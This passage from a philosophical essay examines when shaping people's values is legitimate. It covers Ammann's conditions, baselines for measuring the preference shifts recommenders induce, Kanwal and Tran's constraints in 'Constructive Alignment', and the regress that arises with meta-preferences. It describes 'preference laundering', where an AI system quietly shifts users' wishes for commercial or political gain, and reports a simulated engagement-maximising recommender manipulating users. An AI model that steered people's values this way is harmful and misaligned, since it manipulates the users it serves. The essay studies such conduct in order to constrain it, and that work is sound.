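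Ammann's criterion gives most weight to the freedom to leave or reverse course. Anyone can leave an online forum where members joke about a minority until contempt feels natural, but the members who have come to enjoy the jokes don't want to. One of Ammann's readers compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. A heroin user, for example, might check into a locked clinic, knowing that he will beg to leave within days. Ammann admitted that insisting on legitimacy would sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but she thought that giving it up would risk much worse. Some good changes are also irreversible, since a man who has nursed a dying parent can't unlearn what it was like.

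The last condition is that the influence does not depend on what the influencer stands to gain. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of *preference laundering*, in which an AI system gradually shifts people's wishes in a commercially or politically valuable direction and then appears to serve them by granting those wishes. Yet people with nothing to gain can do great harm. A preacher who has given away everything he owns might persuade parents to value prayer so highly that they refuse to take sick children to a doctor. A piano teacher who earns more when her pupils come to love music and keep taking lessons may teach better because of it. Like Anderson's test for the biases of the powerful, this condition is more useful for identifying whose influence to check than for predicting what the check will find.

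Meeting all five conditions would not guarantee a good result. A group of friends could read accurate reports about a famine abroad and discuss them openly, with no money at stake and no pressure to stay, and still conclude that the suffering of foreigners is no concern of theirs. A loving upbringing fails nearly all the conditions. A small child doesn't know that her parents are shaping her values. She hears fables, can't yet assess them and can't leave, and her parents benefit when she behaves well. The conditions are therefore more useful as evidence than as a definition. Each makes it easier for someone to notice and resist a bad influence, so when one isn't met, there is reason to look more closely.

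### Compared with what?

We can also judge a process by measuring how far it moved a person's values from a baseline, the course those values would otherwise have taken. Carroll and colleagues use a system that does nothing as their baseline, but they note that researchers who study social media disagree about which baseline is right. Some compare a site's recommendations with a feed that shows the newest posts first, and others with random posts, a different recommender system or no site at all.

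The choice of comparison can greatly change the site's measured influence. Suppose Ben would give freedom a weight of 0.7 if he used no news site, 0.6 if he used one that showed the newest stories first, and 0.5 if he used one that picked stories at random. His actual weight is 0.3, so the site's influence is 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2. Someone deciding whether the site should exist needs the first figure, while an engineer choosing between ways of ranking stories needs one of the others.

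Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried out a baseline on simulated users. Ideally, they would have compared each user with someone who could see and take in everything available. Since nobody can do that, they used random recommendations instead. They trained one system to maximise engagement over time. They trained another to choose items that would also have suited the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The totals below show how well the items that users chose suited each set of preferences:

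| Preferences used to judge the items | Engagement only | With the added goals |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system trained only for engagement led users to choose things they would not have valued at all at the start. The added goals largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. The researchers had designed the simulation so that changing people's preferences would increase engagement, so the result shows that the method can work, but not how often real systems need it. They also acknowledge that the method will penalise some harmless changes. Random selection isn't neutral, because it depends on what people publish. If most of the available stories are about crime, a random sample could frighten Ben too.

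Sometimes "no influence" has no clear meaning. Parents can't raise a child without influencing her, and a school that avoids teaching values still shows its pupils how adults treat one another. In other cases the meaning is clear but the baseline is unjust. A baseline of no further influence preserves the effects of earlier influences, good or bad. If a girl has learned that her wishes matter less than her brothers', leaving her values alone keeps that belief in place. One of Ammann's readers worried that selfish and powerful people had caused much of the value change of the past, for instance when leaders stirred up jingoism. Ammann agreed, and added that nobody can fully escape the ideas of their own time and place.

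### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* combines a baseline with several other standards. It describes an AI system that tries to increase a person's estimated well-being while obeying five constraints on how it may change that person.

*Bounded influence* limits how far the system may move someone's preferences. Let θₜ be the person's preferences at step t, π the system's policy, π₀ a baseline policy and d a measure of distance. The constraint compares the average preferences expected under the two policies:

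Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

Here B is a budget for the total, and δ_max is a limit for each step. Suppose the distance is the difference in the weight Ben puts on freedom, and that this weight would have stayed at 0.7 without the crime stories. If it falls to 0.3 in four equal quarterly steps, the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1.0. If it stays at 0.3 for another year, that adds 1.6. A lasting change therefore uses up more of the budget than a passing one, even if it is a valuable lesson.

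The formula has two further problems. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline at each step. With δ_max at 0.4, Ben could go from 0.7 to 0.3 in a single step. To limit speed, they would have to restrict how much the distance can grow from one step to the next. The formula also compares averages, so a system with an even chance of moving Ben to 0.9 or to 0.5 would have a measured influence of zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the probabilities of all the ways a person might change.

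*Epistemic integrity* concerns beliefs about facts. For every belief b that helps to form the person's preferences,

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

In words, the system must not act in a way that is expected to make any of these beliefs less accurate from one step to the next. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about their education could rest on mistaken ideas about learning, and that these preferences changed when someone corrected the ideas. The constraint would prevent a system from exploiting such mistakes. It would not protect Ben, who has no new false belief. It might also rule out a good teacher who lets a class argue for a mistaken view before correcting it, because the pupils' beliefs may become less accurate in the meantime.

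*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran's example is someone who works so much to support their family that the family suffers. A system could help this person notice the problem. But conflict can also be the beginning of learning. A bigot who makes friends with someone from the group he despises will probably feel torn for a while, and a system could keep him coherent by steering him away from the friendship.

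*Reflective endorsement* limits how much the person would object to what happened if they looked back with the preferences they have at the end. Because the test uses those final preferences, the woman who joined the sect would pass easily.

*Empowerment under uncertainty* requires a system to keep more of a person's options open when it is less sure what they want. Those options include coming to think differently, so the requirement offers some protection against Ammann's second risk. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it, and they do not settle how to weigh open options against commitments that are valuable partly because they close some off, such as having children.

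Kanwal and Tran don't claim that these are the only correct constraints. They let the baseline vary with the setting, so a human tutor might be the right comparison for educational software. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences are harmful, as with discrimination, addiction or violence. A system may then have to intervene to protect someone's agency. This concession is sensible, but it requires whoever applies the constraint to decide first which existing values are harmful.

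### Preferences about being changed

People's own meta-preferences might settle these questions without an outside judge. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about what to want from *preference-change preferences*, which are about how those wants may change. Ben might be happy to become more cautious, but only by learning about real dangers, not by reading frightening stories every night.

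People do seem to have such preferences. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI systems that try to influence their users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias, though they disagreed about its direction.

Ashton and Franklin argue that comparing a recommender system's effects with a baseline overlooks these preferences, because some users welcome the way a system changes them. They suggest that a system that could predict its effect on someone should ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. Companies may have little reason to do this. The economist David George (2001) argues that markets do a poor job of serving people's desires about their own desires. For example, a casino earns as much from a gambler who wishes he could stop wanting to play as from one who has no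 such wish.

Meta-preferences can change too, which leads to a regress:

1. Suppose an influence on Ben's weights is acceptable if it respects his meta-preferences.
2. A website could begin by changing his meta-preferences, for example by teaching him to admire people who are always on guard.
3. It could then show him crime stories with his full consent.
4. To object to the second step, we would have to appeal to his preferences about how his meta-preferences may change.
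5. The website could have changed those preferences earlier still.

Ashton and Franklin see the problem and say that nobody knows how easily a system could do this. They point out that meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary ones, although something like a chronic illness can change them. According to Carroll and colleagues, George replies that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that we can still assess people's welfare when their second-order preferences change, as long as the two don't change together. This is a good answer for the gambler, whose wish to stop survives his growing taste for gambling, but it doesn't help with the sect, which changes its members' preferences at both levels.

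Appealing to an idealised person does not avoid the regress. Franklin and colleagues observe that the usual ideals, such as full information and plenty of time to reflect, are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in emotional moments. Stopping the regress requires a standard that doesn't depend on the person's approval at any level, such as a rule against frightening people out of proportion to the danger.

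### Seven cases

We can see where the conditions help by applying them to the four people and three mixed cases. In the therapy case, an anxious woman pays a therapist and comes to care less about what others think of her. In the conversion case, a man joins a church after a year of reading and friendship with its members. In the campaign case, a health ministry shows real footage of people dying of lung cancer, and viewers begin to care more about their health.

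| Case | Open about the influence | Accurate information | Critical capacities working | Free to leave or reverse | No dependence on gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes, if her acquaintances were honest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Not if he was unaware of the selection | True stories, unfair selection | Partly, because of fear | He could stop reading | No |
| Carla | The law was public, but its effect on her wants may not have been obvious | Unknown | Unknown | No | Doubtful, if the government benefited |
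| Dev | Does not apply | Shows what an assault is like, not how common they are | Impaired while he is terrified | No | Does not apply |
| Therapy | Yes | Yes, if the therapist is honest | Weak at first, then stronger | Yes | Doubtful, because she pays for each session |
| Conversion | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes, but he might lose friends | Doubtful, because the church gains a member |
| Fear campaign | Yes | Yes | Partly, because of fear | Viewers can look away | Yes |

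Ana does best, as most people would expect, but the table doesn't show whether her reasons justified such a large shift. Dev's row shows a limit of the whole approach. Openness and gain apply to someone who tries to change another person's values, and Dev's attacker probably wasn't trying to do that. The row would also be the same whether Dev changed out of fear or because he learned how bad an assault can be, so telling these cases apart requires knowing how he came to hold his present reasons.

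The therapist has a financial interest in keeping her client anxious, but if the client becomes better able to judge advice, including the therapist's, that is strong evidence against manipulation. How to judge the convert's change depends partly on whether what the church taught him is true. An atheist and a believer will disagree about that, but they could agree that it would be wrong for a church to drug its converts.

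That agreement supports Ammann's hope of judging a process without judging its result. People can condemn what the cult did to Elsa without having any opinion about jazz. But they still rely on values, such as the value of running one's own life. Someone who believed that only converts escape eternal suffering might think the drugs were justified. So we can often judge a process without taking sides on the values in dispute, but we still need some view of what is good for people.

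Sometimes we can't avoid the dispute itself. The lung cancer campaign and Ben's stories both used true material to frighten people, and many would accept the campaign because they think the fear it causes is in proportion to the danger. To decide whether it is, we need to know how many smokers die early and how bad an early death is compared with the loss of a pleasure. Crime figures would show how far Ben's stories exaggerated the risk of burglary, but to say how frightened he should be of the real risk, we would also need to know how much safety matters compared with freedom, which is what Ben changed his mind about.
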